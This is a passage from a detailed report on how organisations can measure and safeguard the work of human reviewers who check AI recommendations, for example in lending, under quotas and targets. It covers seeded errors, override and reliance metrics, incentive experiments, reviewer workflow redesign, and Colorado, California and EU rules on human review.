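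Logs of review time and opened documents are easy to game. If managers require at least two minutes per case, reviewers can leave a case open while they do something else. If managers count opened documents, reviewers can open them all without reading them.

Asking reviewers about the file is a test that is harder to fake. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes a test of AI skills in which candidates hand in their work, lose access to the AI and then answer questions about what they submitted. Programming courses have already tried this kind of questioning, and roughly one student in three had trouble explaining a program they had handed in, even though many of those programs had passed every test. A lender could ask reviewers, just after they accept a recommendation, what the applicant does for a living. The questions would have to vary, or reviewers would learn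 to read only the lines they expect to be asked about.

### Seeded errors and the airport precedent

An organisation can directly measure the share of errors its reviewers catch by planting known errors among the cases they review. Airports have done this for more than twenty years with threat image projection, which inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the scan of a passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who sees something suspicious presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was fake. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without the inserted image.

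In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million projected threat images seen by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the screeners' scores with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their bags. Screeners found the item in 79% of these tests. A screener whose score on the projected images was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% better odds of finding it. Seeded errors can therefore predict how people do on a more realistic test. But the projected images were easier than the covert tests, so a score of 90% on them doesn't mean a screener will find 90% of real weapons.

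Test images are often unrealistic. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 projected images. They judged that 34% had a visual flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through another object, or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for loose items in trays and 8% for bags. Screeners who learn to recognise the flaws may start looking for them instead of for weapons.

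Altered AI outputs can also look artificial, and if the organisation reuses the AI's past mistakes instead, reviewers may remember the file. Yin and colleagues argue that looking artificial matters less when finding the error is the hard part. In proofreading, for example, a planted mistake still works as a test if reviewers can find it only by reading the whole text carefully.

The kind of error planted also matters. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The best system caught 71 of them. Seven were missed by every system, and in all seven Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. A lender that plants only wrong figures would not learn whether its reviewers notice a missing document.

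Litvak didn't measure false alarms, and the airport study couldn't measure them properly because the airport's system recorded only the total number of rejected bags, many of which contained nothing more serious than a large bottle of liquid. Without a false override rate, an organisation can't calculate sensitivity or criterion, and a reviewer who objects to everything would seem to perform perfectly. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends placing true but surprising statements beside the errors. In a loan queue, these could be correct recommendations that look odd, such as approving an applicant with a low income and large savings.

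Seeding also changes the behaviour it measures. If 5% of recommendations are wrong and the organisation plants errors in another 2% of cases, reviewers see more errors than they otherwise would and may become more willing to object. Airports want this effect, because people tend to miss things that almost never appear. But the catch rate from a seeded queue may overstate how many errors reviewers would catch in an unseeded one.

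When scores have consequences, reviewers have a reason to memorise planted cases or share lists of them. EU rules require extra training for airport screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise staff for their scores. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, the average score rose over the four years. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year, but it is unclear from the data how much of the rise came from better detection and how much from familiarity with the images.

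Covert tests give airports a second measure that doesn't depend on the stored images. A lender could also submit a few complete fictitious applications, without tying the results to anyone's pay. If scores on the planted errors rise and the covert results don't, reviewers have probably learned to recognise the planted errors. With either kind of test, the software has to cancel any decision on a fictitious case before it takes effect.

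### How many seeded errors are enough?

A reviewer who meets two seeded errors a day needs 50 working days to reach 100. If they catch 60 of the 100, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100), or 4.9 percentage points, so the true catch rate could easily be from 50% to 70%. Halving the standard error takes 400 seeded errors, or 200 working days, and by then the AI system may well have changed.

The airport figures are similar. In the first six months, Buser and colleagues needed 93 images per screener for a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners and the rest was luck. In the last six months they needed 189, because most screeners scored near the top and so differed less. They consider 0.7 good enough for comparing groups, but for decisions that affect an individual, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend at least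 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. Reaching 0.9 would have taken between 357 and 728 images per screener in six months, and no screener saw enough in the last six months.

It takes far fewer to identify someone who isn't reviewing at all. A reviewer who misses ten seeded errors in a row has, with 95% confidence, a catch rate below 26%, and 29 misses in a row put it below 10%. At two a day, the first ten take only a week. (A reviewer who normally catches 60% would miss ten in a row about once in 10,000 attempts.)

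Teams are also easier to measure than individuals. Fifty reviewers who each see two seeded errors a day produce 100 results daily between them. An organisation can therefore find out quickly whether its review process works, but it should wait much longer before ranking individual reviewers.

Measuring false override rates takes large samples because the rates are so low. Among 100 correct recommendations, a 2% rate produces about two overrides, and a 0.3% rate most likely produces none. The formulas also don't work with a count of zero, because z(0%) is infinite. The usual correction adds half a case to the count and one to the total, so zero overrides in 100 becomes 0.5 in 101.

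### Second opinions, appeals and outcomes

False overrides are easy to find in real cases. All 19 of Reviewer A's are among A's 49 overrides, so a colleague can recheck all 49. The errors that A missed are harder to find because there are only 20 among 951 acceptances. Rechecking a random 100 acceptances would turn up about two.

The colleague should see neither A's decision nor the system's recommendation, since either could sway their judgement. Even then, the colleague will make mistakes. If they recheck all 951 acceptances and are right 90% of the time, they would object to about 18 of the 20 wrong ones and 93 of the 931 right ones, so somebody would have to settle about 111 disagreements to find the 18 errors.

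Checking whether two reviewers agree is a poor substitute for checking their decisions against a known answer, and paying them to agree is worse. If both lose money when they disagree, each will try to guess what the other will decide. When both can see the AI's recommendation, the safest guess is that the other will accept it.

Appeals and later outcomes are incomplete, so they are more useful for comparing reviewers than for estimating an error rate. As the insurance cases showed, few people appeal, and those who do tend to have stronger cases. If the software assigns cases at random, the people each reviewer turned down should be about equally likely to appeal a bad decision, so a reviewer with twice as many reversals as a colleague over several thousand cases is probably doing worse. This comparison stops working if managers are under pressure to reduce reversals, because they can also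 do that by making appeals harder. Similarly, reviewers whom a lender judges by defaults can reduce them by turning down every doubtful applicant.

### Did the reviewer see the error and let it through?

A low catch rate can mean that reviewers overlook errors or that they notice them but accept the recommendation anyway. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two measures that can distinguish these cases. Both require people to record their own answer before they see the AI's.

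- Relative AI reliance covers the cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance covers the cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share in which the person kept the right answer.

Suppose a reviewer working alone gets 80% of cases right, whether or not the AI is right. In 1,000 cases with 50 wrong recommendations, there will be 190 in which only the AI is right and 40 in which only the reviewer is. If the reviewer switches to the AI's answer in 171 of the 190, relative AI reliance is 90%. If they keep their own answer in 10 of the 40, relative self-reliance is 25%. They then catch only 10 of the 50 wrong recommendations, a catch rate of 20%. This low rate isn't good evidence that the reviewer needs training, because in 30 of the 40 cases they missed,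 they had the right answer and gave it up.

That would fit either automation bias or pressure from a target, and the two-step procedure can't distinguish between them without a comparison group that has no target.

Researchers have been slow to adopt these measures. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, of which ten used relative AI reliance and nine used relative self-reliance. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, which, like an acceptance rate, doesn't show whether they were right to agree. The participants were novices in 20 of the studies, so there is little evidence on what scores to expect from professionals.

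In an ordinary queue, the recommendation is on the screen from the start, so neither measure is available. An organisation could hide it for a small sample of cases until the reviewer has given an answer. But answering first changes how people behave. In the alien-medicine experiment, time pressure had less effect on people who had already answered. The sample would show what reviewers are able to notice, but might overstate how often they act on it in their normal work.

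Managers should also keep the two measures separate, because a combined score can improve even when reviewers don't catch more errors. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's advice raised overall appropriate reliance, a combined score, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

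Each measure is easy to inflate on its own. A reviewer can get a perfect score for relative AI reliance by typing a careless first answer and always switching to the AI's, or a perfect score for relative self-reliance by never switching. Raising both at once requires knowing when the AI is wrong. A reviewer can still get around both measures by finding out the recommendation early, perhaps from a colleague's screen, and entering it as their own first answer. The two answers then match, so the case drops out of both measures.

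### Isolating the effect of a target

These instruments can show that reviewers are missing errors, but to find out whether a target is the reason, an organisation has to compare reviewers who work under the target with those who don't.

An organisation can introduce the target in different branches at different times, much as the Chinese medical-device company did when it halved its target for AI queries. Suppose the first branch adopts the target in March and its catch rate on seeded errors falls from 60% to 45%. Over the same weeks, the rate in a branch without the target falls from 60% to 55%, perhaps because its reviewers have got used to a better system. The best estimate of the target's effect is then a fall of 10 points, the difference between the two falls. A similar drop when the second branch adopts the target would strengthen the evidence that the target is responsible. The comparison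 is misleading if managers start with the branches that worry them most, because those may already have been getting worse.

An organisation could avoid this by randomly assigning its reviewers both their cases and a quota of 80, 100 or 120 cases a day. Each reviewer should keep the same quota throughout, since people who have learned to hurry may go on hurrying after the pressure ends. Each quota group needs about 170 seeded errors to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 60% to 45%. A group of twenty reviewers who each see two seeded errors a day would reach that number in a little over four days, but a real trial should run for longer because reviewers differ and need time to adapt.

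Where mistakes could hurt someone, a second person should check the cases handled under the tougher quotas, or the trial can use a simulated queue. Sandia National Laboratories' *Airport security officers at TSA gaining insight from Sandia human behavior studies* describes research in which US airport officers viewed about 1,000 baggage images on computers with special software, and mentions earlier work on what their supervisors emphasised. An employer with a similar set-up could change the target while keeping everything else the same.

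The easiest test is to compare reviews before and after an existing deadline. The US patent office, for example, checks its examiners' quotas every two weeks. If a similar quota pushes reviewers to accept recommendations, the share of errors they catch should fall in the last day or two before the check and recover straight afterwards, with the largest fall among those who are behind. Tiredness at the end of the week would also affect reviewers who had already met the quota.

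Reviewers may save their easy cases for the deadline, which would raise the acceptance rate without any loss of care. The software should therefore seed errors at random as it opens each case, so that reviewers cannot choose when they see them. A deadline study can also miss a harmful target if the quota is so tight that reviewers hurry every day, because the last day will then look like the others.

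Reviewers and managers can also game a trial. Reviewers who know that the result will decide next year's quota have a reason to do badly under the toughest one, and a manager who likes the target can schedule the trial for a quiet month. The organisation can guard against the manager's gaming by fixing the dates and the measure of success in advance. To check whether reviewers are doing badly on purpose, it can compare their results on the seeded errors with their results on covert cases, which they don't know are part of the trial.

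## Which targets and workflows give reviewers room to disagree?

If a trial shows that a target makes reviewers miss errors, the organisation can drop the target, but it will need a replacement because applicants are still waiting and some reviewers are careless. Researchers have tested few of the alternatives on professionals who review AI recommendations under a quota, and much of the practical experience comes from other kinds of inspection.

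### Scoring catches and false overrides together

A lender could replace its acceptance target with a score based on whether reviewers' overrides were right. If it considers missing an error ten times as bad as overriding a correct recommendation, reviewers could gain ten points for each error they catch and lose one for each correct recommendation they override. The table applies this score to 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and includes Reviewers A and B from earlier.

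| Reviewer | Errors caught | Correct recommendations overridden | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, who reads the files | 30 | 19 | 281 |
| B, who overrides 49 at random | 2 or 3 | 46 or 47 | about −22 |
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overrides everything | 50 | 950 | −450 |

Only the reviewer who reads the files gets a positive score. This depends on the weights, since a reviewer who overrode everything would also get a positive score if catching an error earned more than 19 points. If errors are harmful enough to justify that weight, the system probably isn't accurate enough for those cases.

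Researchers already count the two kinds of override separately. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* calls them corrective and detrimental. But nobody seems to have tested a workplace target based on both counts. Such a target would also depend on seeded errors, which have the drawbacks and loopholes already described.

Measuring one reviewer takes so long that the lender would probably have to score whole teams, which weakens the incentive. In a team of ten, a reviewer who catches one more error raises the team's average score by only a tenth as much as it would raise their own score.

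### Setting volume from measured review time

Cervical cancer screening in the US has a volume rule that other organisations could copy. Laboratory staff examine slides of cells and pass most of them as negative, so a hurried reader can easily miss an abnormality. Under the rule, quoted in a presentation to a federal advisory committee (Roberson, 2012), a supervisor sets each reader's maximum based on their measured performance and reassesses it at least every six months. Nobody may examine more than 100 slides in 24 hours, and this limit "must not be employed as an individual's performance target".

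A reader who examines 100 slides in an eight-hour day has 4.8 minutes for each. Proposed New York State standards from the Wadsworth Center (2026) would limit readers to 80 gynaecological slides a day, or 6 minutes each. A laboratory that moved from 100 to 80 slides per reader would need 25% more readers to do the same work.

A lender could set its own limit by giving reviewers different daily volumes and finding the point at which they start to catch fewer seeded errors. The limit also has to allow for the extra time overrides take. Laboratories face a similar problem when a machine picks out parts of a slide for the reader to check. The slide counts as half a slide towards the limit if the reader sees nothing abnormal in those parts, and as one and a half if they see something and must examine the whole slide, according to CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*.

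The suspicious slide therefore uses three times as much of the day's allowance. The same ratio fits the earlier lending example, in which a careful check takes 4 minutes and an override adds 8. If the lender counted each override as three cases, a reviewer who finished 93 cases, including 4 overrides, would meet a quota of 100 without accepting any recommendation unread.

This credit could tempt a reviewer who is behind on a quota to override correct recommendations, which is one reason to watch the false override rate. A limit doesn't create this temptation, but managers may still treat the limit as the expected amount. Gill (2012), in *Automated Cytology Workload*, thought almost any reduction in the slide limit would help, but that changing the numbers alone wasn't enough.

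#### Targeting the wait instead of the reading

Applicants care how long they wait for an answer, and most of that time may pass before anyone opens the file. Meta (2022) based its speed goal for code reviewers on waiting time. It measured how long each change waited for a reviewer to act, and tried to reduce that time for the slowest quarter of changes. To detect rubber-stamping, it also tracked "Eyeball Time", the total time reviewers spent looking at a change.

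One tool sent a chat message about an overdue change to the people most likely to review it. Average waiting time fell by 7%, and the share of changes that waited more than three days fell by 12%. This kind of gain doesn't require anybody to read faster. Another tool offered reviewers a new change as soon as they finished one, and review actions per day rose by 17%. Reviewers could have been doing more reviewing or just clicking faster. Figures for Eyeball Time, a record of review time, would help readers tell which, but Meta didn't publish them. Such records are also easy to inflate.

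### Paying for independent judgement

Experiments with AI advice usually pay people a fixed reward for each correct answer, whether they accept the AI's answer or work out their own. *When Thinking Pays Off* criticises this because even someone who would do better alone can find it worthwhile to accept the AI's answer to avoid the effort of solving the problem.

The paper proposes a bonus for correct answers that people work out themselves. To offset the cost of effort, the bonus should equal that cost divided by the person's chance of being right. For someone who is right 97% of the time and whose effort costs 30 cents, the bonus would be about 31 cents.

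In a test of two bonus schemes, 180 people had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. They saw the AI's label and its confidence, and could either accept the label or choose from 16 categories on a new screen. One group got the usual flat pay, the second could earn a bonus on every photograph, and the third could earn one only on photographs where the AI had low confidence. In all three groups, the most anyone could earn for the photographs was £1.80.

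| | Flat pay | Bonus on every photograph | Bonus when the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for a correct answer | 6p | 3p, plus 3p for solving it alone | 3p, plus 6p for solving it alone if eligible |
| Accepted the AI's label without trying to solve | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy on photographs where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
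| Photographs completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses greatly reduced reliance on the AI, but the bonus on every photograph didn't improve the answers. People in that group often chose to solve a photograph and then entered the AI's label anyway, at a rate of 45.4% compared with 17.3% under flat pay. Some of these matches must have been honest agreement, but several participants said they had chosen to solve photographs just to collect the bonus. According to the paper, badly designed incentives can distort behaviour and make performance worse.

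The drop in reliance is much too large to be chance, but the evidence on accuracy is far weaker. Although the paper reports statistically significant differences in overall accuracy, they are only about a tenth of a standard deviation, and with 60 people in each group, differences that small would normally be indistinguishable from chance. Even the 7-point gain on the photographs where people usually beat the AI is only a quarter of a standard deviation.

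The targeted bonus also slowed people down. Multiplying the average number of photographs by the average accuracy gives roughly 15.4 correct and 8.2 wrong answers per person with the bonus, compared with 16.3 and 9.1 under flat pay. An employer would prefer the targeted bonus only if avoiding a wrong answer matters at least as much as getting another right one.

Flat pay for accuracy may still be better than no reward. In the experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), paying for correct answers made people with AI advice more accurate and more willing to say they didn't know. A review queue could also let reviewers say they don't know, with a button that passes a doubtful case to a colleague and doesn't count against either of them. Reviewers could use it to get rid of difficult cases, so the manager should watch how often each person presses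 it.

### Judging before seeing the recommendation

Reviewers who see the recommendation first may never form their own opinion. The software can delay the recommendation until they have entered an answer. This is an example of cognitive forcing, a design that interrupts quick decisions to make people think.

In the best-known early test, *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people recruited online to look at photographs of meals, find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a replacement. A simulated AI made suggestions and was wrong about the ingredient in a quarter of the questions. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion.

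When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion right away followed its choice of ingredient 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people using the three forcing designs. The share who found the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27%, still well below the 49% without any AI. The experiment found no significant difference between the three designs, so it doesn't show that answering first is better than waiting.

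Designs that forced people to think had almost no effect on overall accuracy, which implies that participants made more mistakes when the AI was right. Participants also found these designs more complex. People who enjoy mental effort tended to benefit most, so reviewers who tend to skim may benefit least.

Professionals responded in a similar way, though less strongly. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw its output from the start reported it 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who gave their own answer first. On findings that radiologists tend to agree about, the group that answered first was right slightly more often when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and slightly less often when the AI was right (94% against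 96%). Answering first took no more time on average.

After seeing the AI's output, the radiologists revised only about 5% of the first answers that conflicted with it, even though the AI was more accurate than they were. Making a judgement first can protect reviewers from the AI's mistakes, but it can also stop them from using the AI to correct their own.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial with 70 doctors, found no overall benefit from answering diagnostic cases before consulting a version of GPT-4. Doctors who consulted the AI first scored 85% on average and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who consulted the AI first did 8.9% better. The AI did at least as well as either group, so the trial mostly tested whether doctors could use good advice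 rather than catch bad advice.

Doctors in the trial who answered first then pasted their answers into the AI, which had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering them. Judging by the transcripts, it didn't always do so. An organisation that wants two independent opinions should therefore keep the reviewer's first answer from the AI, and the AI's answer from the reviewer, until both have answered.

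Other forms of cognitive forcing have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three designs failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues asked 214 people to review an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks. Some had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some had to do both, and some got no questions. People who identified assumptions accepted flawed work less often than those who considered changes, but no group did significantly better than the one that got no questions. Participants nevertheless thought the question about changes was more helpful than the one about assumptions.

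Asking reviewers to answer before they see the recommendation makes the most sense when they have information the system lacks, as the car-parts buyers did about new products. A lender whose system is usually better than its reviewers might hide the recommendation in only a random fifth of cases, enough to keep reviewers in practice.

### Making acceptance and override equally easy

RealPage and the Home Office asked for an explanation only when people refused a recommendation. The obvious remedy is to ask for the same explanation when they accept one. If each explanation takes 20 seconds, a reviewer who accepts 95 cases a day will spend about 32 minutes explaining acceptances, or 8% of a 400-minute day. Asking for explanations of only a random tenth of all decisions would cut this to about 3 minutes.

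Reviewers can paste the same sentence into every text box, so the question should require a fact from the file, such as the applicant's largest monthly payment. Developers may still want to know why reviewers override recommendations, but a short list of clickable reasons will often be enough.

The organisation can also make checking easier. According to *AI Watchdog*, five studies with 731 participants found that explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. For example, telling a reviewer that an applicant has "insufficient income" doesn't make checking much easier, but a link to the bank statement line the system used would let the reviewer see at once whether it had misread a number.

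A minimum review time makes acceptance slower. Locking the "accept" button for 30 seconds would prevent batch approvals like those at Cigna, without delaying reviewers on files that take four minutes to read. But reviewers can wait out the lock without reading the file, and a long lock would slow down people who have found a faster way to check. The lock should therefore last only long enough to prevent approvals made too quickly for anyone to have considered the file.

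### Second reviews, rotation and long runs of approvals

Unlike overrides, wrong acceptances usually attract no attention. Cervical screening laboratories address the equivalent problem by rechecking slides that readers have passed. Under a standard that New York's Clinical Laboratory Evaluation Program (2016) proposed, laboratories would re-examine at least 10% of the gynaecological slides that readers had called negative, choosing some at random and others from patients at higher risk. The recheck would count towards the second reader's workload limit, so the laboratory couldn't add it to a full day's work. Under federal guidance, the first readers shouldn't know which slides the laboratory will pick.

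A lender faces a difficult choice about whether to recheck overrides more often than acceptances. Rechecking every override would correct more mistakes, but reviewers would know that their decisions are always checked when they disagree with the AI and rarely when they accept its recommendation. Giving every decision the same chance of a second review removes that incentive to accept. Under either policy, an override should take effect immediately unless acceptances also have to wait for the second reviewer.

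The GitHub study of code reviewers recommended rotating reviewers and auditing long runs of approvals, but it didn't test either. Rotation might interrupt a habit of approving, and it brings in someone who hasn't learned to trust the system on a particular kind of case. It also takes people away from the cases they know best. And it may not reduce haste, since participants in the study on prescribing medicines for aliens kept working fast even after the clocks disappeared.

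An alarm for long runs of acceptances has to allow for runs that happen by chance. Reviewer A, who accepts 95.1% of recommendations, would by chance accept 50 in a row about once every 230 cases, and 100 in a row about once every 3,000. An alarm at 50 would mostly interrupt reviewers who were doing their job. An alarm at 100 would be more useful, provided it only sent some of those cases for a second review. Reviewers who knew the limit could reset the count with an unnecessary override after 99 acceptances, though this would raise their false override rate.

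### Protecting people who object

A reviewer who expects to be blamed for a wrong override needs to be surer before making one. A protected override can't lead to discipline or a lower rating if the reviewer made it in good faith, even if it turns out to be wrong. This protection only works if the organisation defines good faith, for example as having a reason, at the time of the decision, that refers to something in the file.

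With this protection, some reviewers will keep overriding correct recommendations. If a reviewer's false override rate is high across many cases, a manager can provide training or move the reviewer to other work without punishing any single decision. Reviewers could also abuse the protection by giving vague reasons, but a second reviewer should be able to spot these. No experiment seems to have measured how much this kind of protection changes decisions. The effect would probably depend on what happened to the first few people who relied on it.

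Some errors are too widespread to correct one at a time. If a broken data feed makes the system read every applicant's monthly income as annual, a reviewer who notices can override the recommendations in their own cases, but colleagues may go on accepting the rest. On Toyota's production lines, a worker who sees a fault can pull a cord to call a team leader, and the line stops if the two can't solve the problem in time. A reviewer could have a similar right to pause all recommendations of one kind until somebody investigates.

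The drawback of a pause is delay. If a team handles 640 cases in a 400-minute day and one kind of case makes up a tenth of them, pausing that kind for an hour delays about ten applicants. Reviewers would gain little by pausing a queue to avoid work, because other cases would keep coming. Managers are more likely to undermine the right to pause, for instance by counting each pause against the team that asked for it. A bad pattern of recommendations is also harder to see than a badly fitted car door, and reviewers may notice it only when several of them compare cases.

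Repeated overrides should also reach the people who can change the model. Otherwise, reviewers have to correct the same mistake every day and may eventually stop. But developers shouldn't train the model on overrides that nobody has checked. Of Reviewer A's 49 overrides, 19 were wrong, so a model trained on all of them would learn A's mistakes along with the corrections. A second reviewer should first confirm a sample of each type of override, and the developers should have a deadline to fix the problem or explain why they won't.

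### A redesign for ten reviewers

Suppose a lender receives 2,000 applications a day and expects each of its ten reviewers to complete 200. As in the earlier example, each reviewer has 400 minutes a day, a careful check takes 4 minutes and catches 80% of errors, an override adds 8 minutes, and the system is wrong in 5% of cases. Reviewers who check carefully also wrongly override 2% of the system's correct recommendations. A real lender would have to measure its own figures.

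A carefully checked case takes about 4.5 minutes on average, including the time for overrides. The ten reviewers can therefore check about 894 cases a day, and they accept the other 1,106 unread.

In the redesign, the lender drops the target of 200 and keeps pay fixed. Each day, eight people do first reviews and two do second reviews, and the roles rotate so that everyone spends one day in five on second reviews. First reviewers enter their own answer before they see the recommendation, and give a one-line reason whether they accept or override it. These steps add about half a minute, so each case takes 5 minutes and the eight first reviewers can complete 640 a day.

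Sixteen of those cases, or 2.5%, contain seeded errors, two for each first reviewer, and the other 624 are real applications. The software reveals a seeded error as soon as someone overrides it, so nobody spends 8 minutes on its paperwork.

The second reviewers recheck a random 15% of these cases, about 94, without seeing the recommendation or the first reviewer's decision. At 5 minutes each, this takes 470 of their combined 800 minutes. Making 16 seeded errors at 10 minutes each takes another 160. They spend the remaining 170 minutes settling the day's disagreements, which should number about five, and reporting repeated errors to the developers. Because everyone rotates, the software must never show a seeded error to the person who made it.

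The manager sees a dashboard for the team:

| Measure | Source | Normal figure | When the manager acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | Seeded errors | 80% | Below 70% over a month |
| False override rate | Second reviews of overrides | 2% | Above 4% over a month |
| Errors in accepted cases | Second reviews of acceptances | About 1% | Above 2% over a month |
| Waiting time | Queue records | Depends on staffing | Above the time promised to applicants |
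| Acceptance rate and time per case | Review software | 94% and 5 minutes | No target, but a sudden change needs explaining |

About 320 seeded errors a month are enough to measure the team's catch rate to within roughly 4 percentage points, but far too few to rank ten individual reviewers. The manager looks at one person's results only after an extreme result, such as ten missed seeded errors in a row.

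| Per day | Old target | Redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Applications completed | 2,000 | 624 |
| Applications somebody checked | 894 | 624 |
| Applications accepted unread | 1,106 | 0 |
| Errors caught | 36 of 100 | 25 of 31 |

The team's throughput falls by 69% counting all applications, and by 30%, or 270 a day, counting only those that somebody checked. Of those 270, about 179 are lost because two people have moved to second reviews, 75 because of the first answers and written reasons, and 16 because of the seeded errors.

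Reviewing the other 1,376 applications to the same standard would take about 22 more people. If the lender instead openly let the system decide that many, chosen at random, the team would catch 25 errors a day, down from 36. The redesign would then have made decisions worse overall, although the lender would know how many errors it was missing.

The lender can avoid this by sending reviewers the cases where the system is least reliable. If the system is wrong about those applications one and a half times as often as average, the team will complete about 604 a day and catch 36 errors, as many as before. A lender whose system can't identify its likely mistakes that well would have to hire more reviewers or make applicants wait.

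## Do laws on human review reach performance targets?

The lender in the redesign processes far fewer applications with the same ten people. A competitor that keeps its target of 200 a day will look cheaper and faster, unless its reviews don't legally count as human review. Most laws on human review describe what a reviewer must know or be free to do, but few mention how much time the reviewer gets.

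Laws on human review work in two ways. Some regulate automated decisions but exempt decisions that a person really makes, so an organisation whose reviewers rubber-stamp the AI's recommendations loses the exemption. Others require human review, so rubber-stamping breaks the law, though someone would have to prove it.

| Rule | Type | Does it mention the reviewer's time, workload or targets? | Could a sign-off in seconds satisfy it? |
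|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado Rule 6.2 | Exemption | Yes, time | No |
| California privacy rules | Exemption | No | No, on their wording |
| GDPR Article 22 | Exemption | No, but some regulators' guidance does | No, on regulators' reading |
| Colorado review on request | Duty | The August draft barred steering by management | In simple cases |
| California SB 947 | Duty | No | Possibly |
| California SB 1120 | Duty | No | No, but it's hard to prove |
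| EU AI Act Article 14 | Duty | No | Probably |

### Laws that exempt decisions a person really made

Colorado's Automated Decision-Making Technology Act covers systems that "materially influence" important decisions about people, such as whether they get a job, a loan or a home. An organisation that uses such a system must tell people, explain unfavourable decisions within 30 days and offer a human review on request. The organisation can avoid these duties by showing that the system's output did not materially influence the decision.

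The state's attorney general adopted detailed rules on 19 November 2026, due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Staney (2026) quotes the main passages in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters. Under Rule 6.2, a score, rank or recommendation is presumed to have influenced the decision if the organisation reviewed it before or while deciding. An employer can rebut this presumption by showing that the decision-maker independently analysed substantial other information, and had the authority, the expertise and "the time reasonably necessary" to do so.

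In the rules' hiring example, a manager who interviews candidates, reads their work samples and also sees their AI scores falls under the presumption, but can probably rebut it with evidence of that review. The manager can't rebut it if they hired the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else.

The reference to time was added after August, when the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two versions of the test that didn't mention it. The stricter version would have exempted only outputs with a trivial effect on the decision. Its examples of good evidence included a judgement that the reviewer had recorded before seeing the output, much like the "answer first" workflow described earlier. The other version exempted any output that wasn't a "substantial factor". The legal blog Byte Back (2026) suggested that companies would find this second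 version easier to satisfy, and the department chose it for its October draft.

Adding a time requirement makes the easier version considerably harder to meet for an employer with a quota. If a reviewer needs 4 minutes for a careful check but has 400 minutes to complete 200 cases, the employer would have to argue that 2 minutes per case were enough, and its own target would be evidence against it. An adherence target raises a different problem, because a reviewer who loses a bonus by disagreeing may not have real authority to disagree. But the passages Staney quotes don't mention pay or ratings, so the attorney general would have to make that argument.

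An employer that loses the argument can keep its quota. It only has to treat the system as covered and send the notices. Enforcement is also limited, as Staney explains. Only the attorney general can bring a case, employers get 60 days to fix a violation, and a court order in a challenge by the AI company xAI has paused enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules.

Businesses object that the presumption also applies to good reviewers. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) criticised the October draft for applying the presumption whenever the decision matched the output. It would apply even to a trained reviewer who independently reached the same conclusion. Crenshaw argued that the trigger therefore "penalizes accuracy rather than measuring it" and would weaken the incentive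 to have human review at all.

The first half of this objection is right. Reviewer A, who reads the files, accepts 95.1% of recommendations, so agreement would have triggered the presumption in nearly all of A's cases. But a reviewer who rubber-stamps recommendations also agrees with the system, so the law needs other evidence to tell the two apart. The adopted wording that Staney quotes seems to have dropped agreement as a condition, and it lists disagreement with the output as evidence for the employer. Crenshaw's point about incentives is weaker. A firm that automates completely is covered by the law anyway, so a firm that reviews properly still benefits from documenting its reviews, though the paperwork may cost more than the exemption is worth.

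Colorado's act also excludes tools that people use solely to summarise, organise or present information for human review. A reviewer with 2 minutes may read only the summary, so a misleading summary could decide the outcome even without a score or recommendation.

California's new privacy rules, which also take effect on 1 January 2027, exempt a decision if it has enough "human involvement". According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, must analyse it along with any other relevant information, and must have the authority to change the decision. Nobody could do that analysis on a real file in a few seconds, but the test has no separate time requirement, so a regulator would have to infer from the quota that the analysis never happened.

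#### What European regulators mean by "meaningful"

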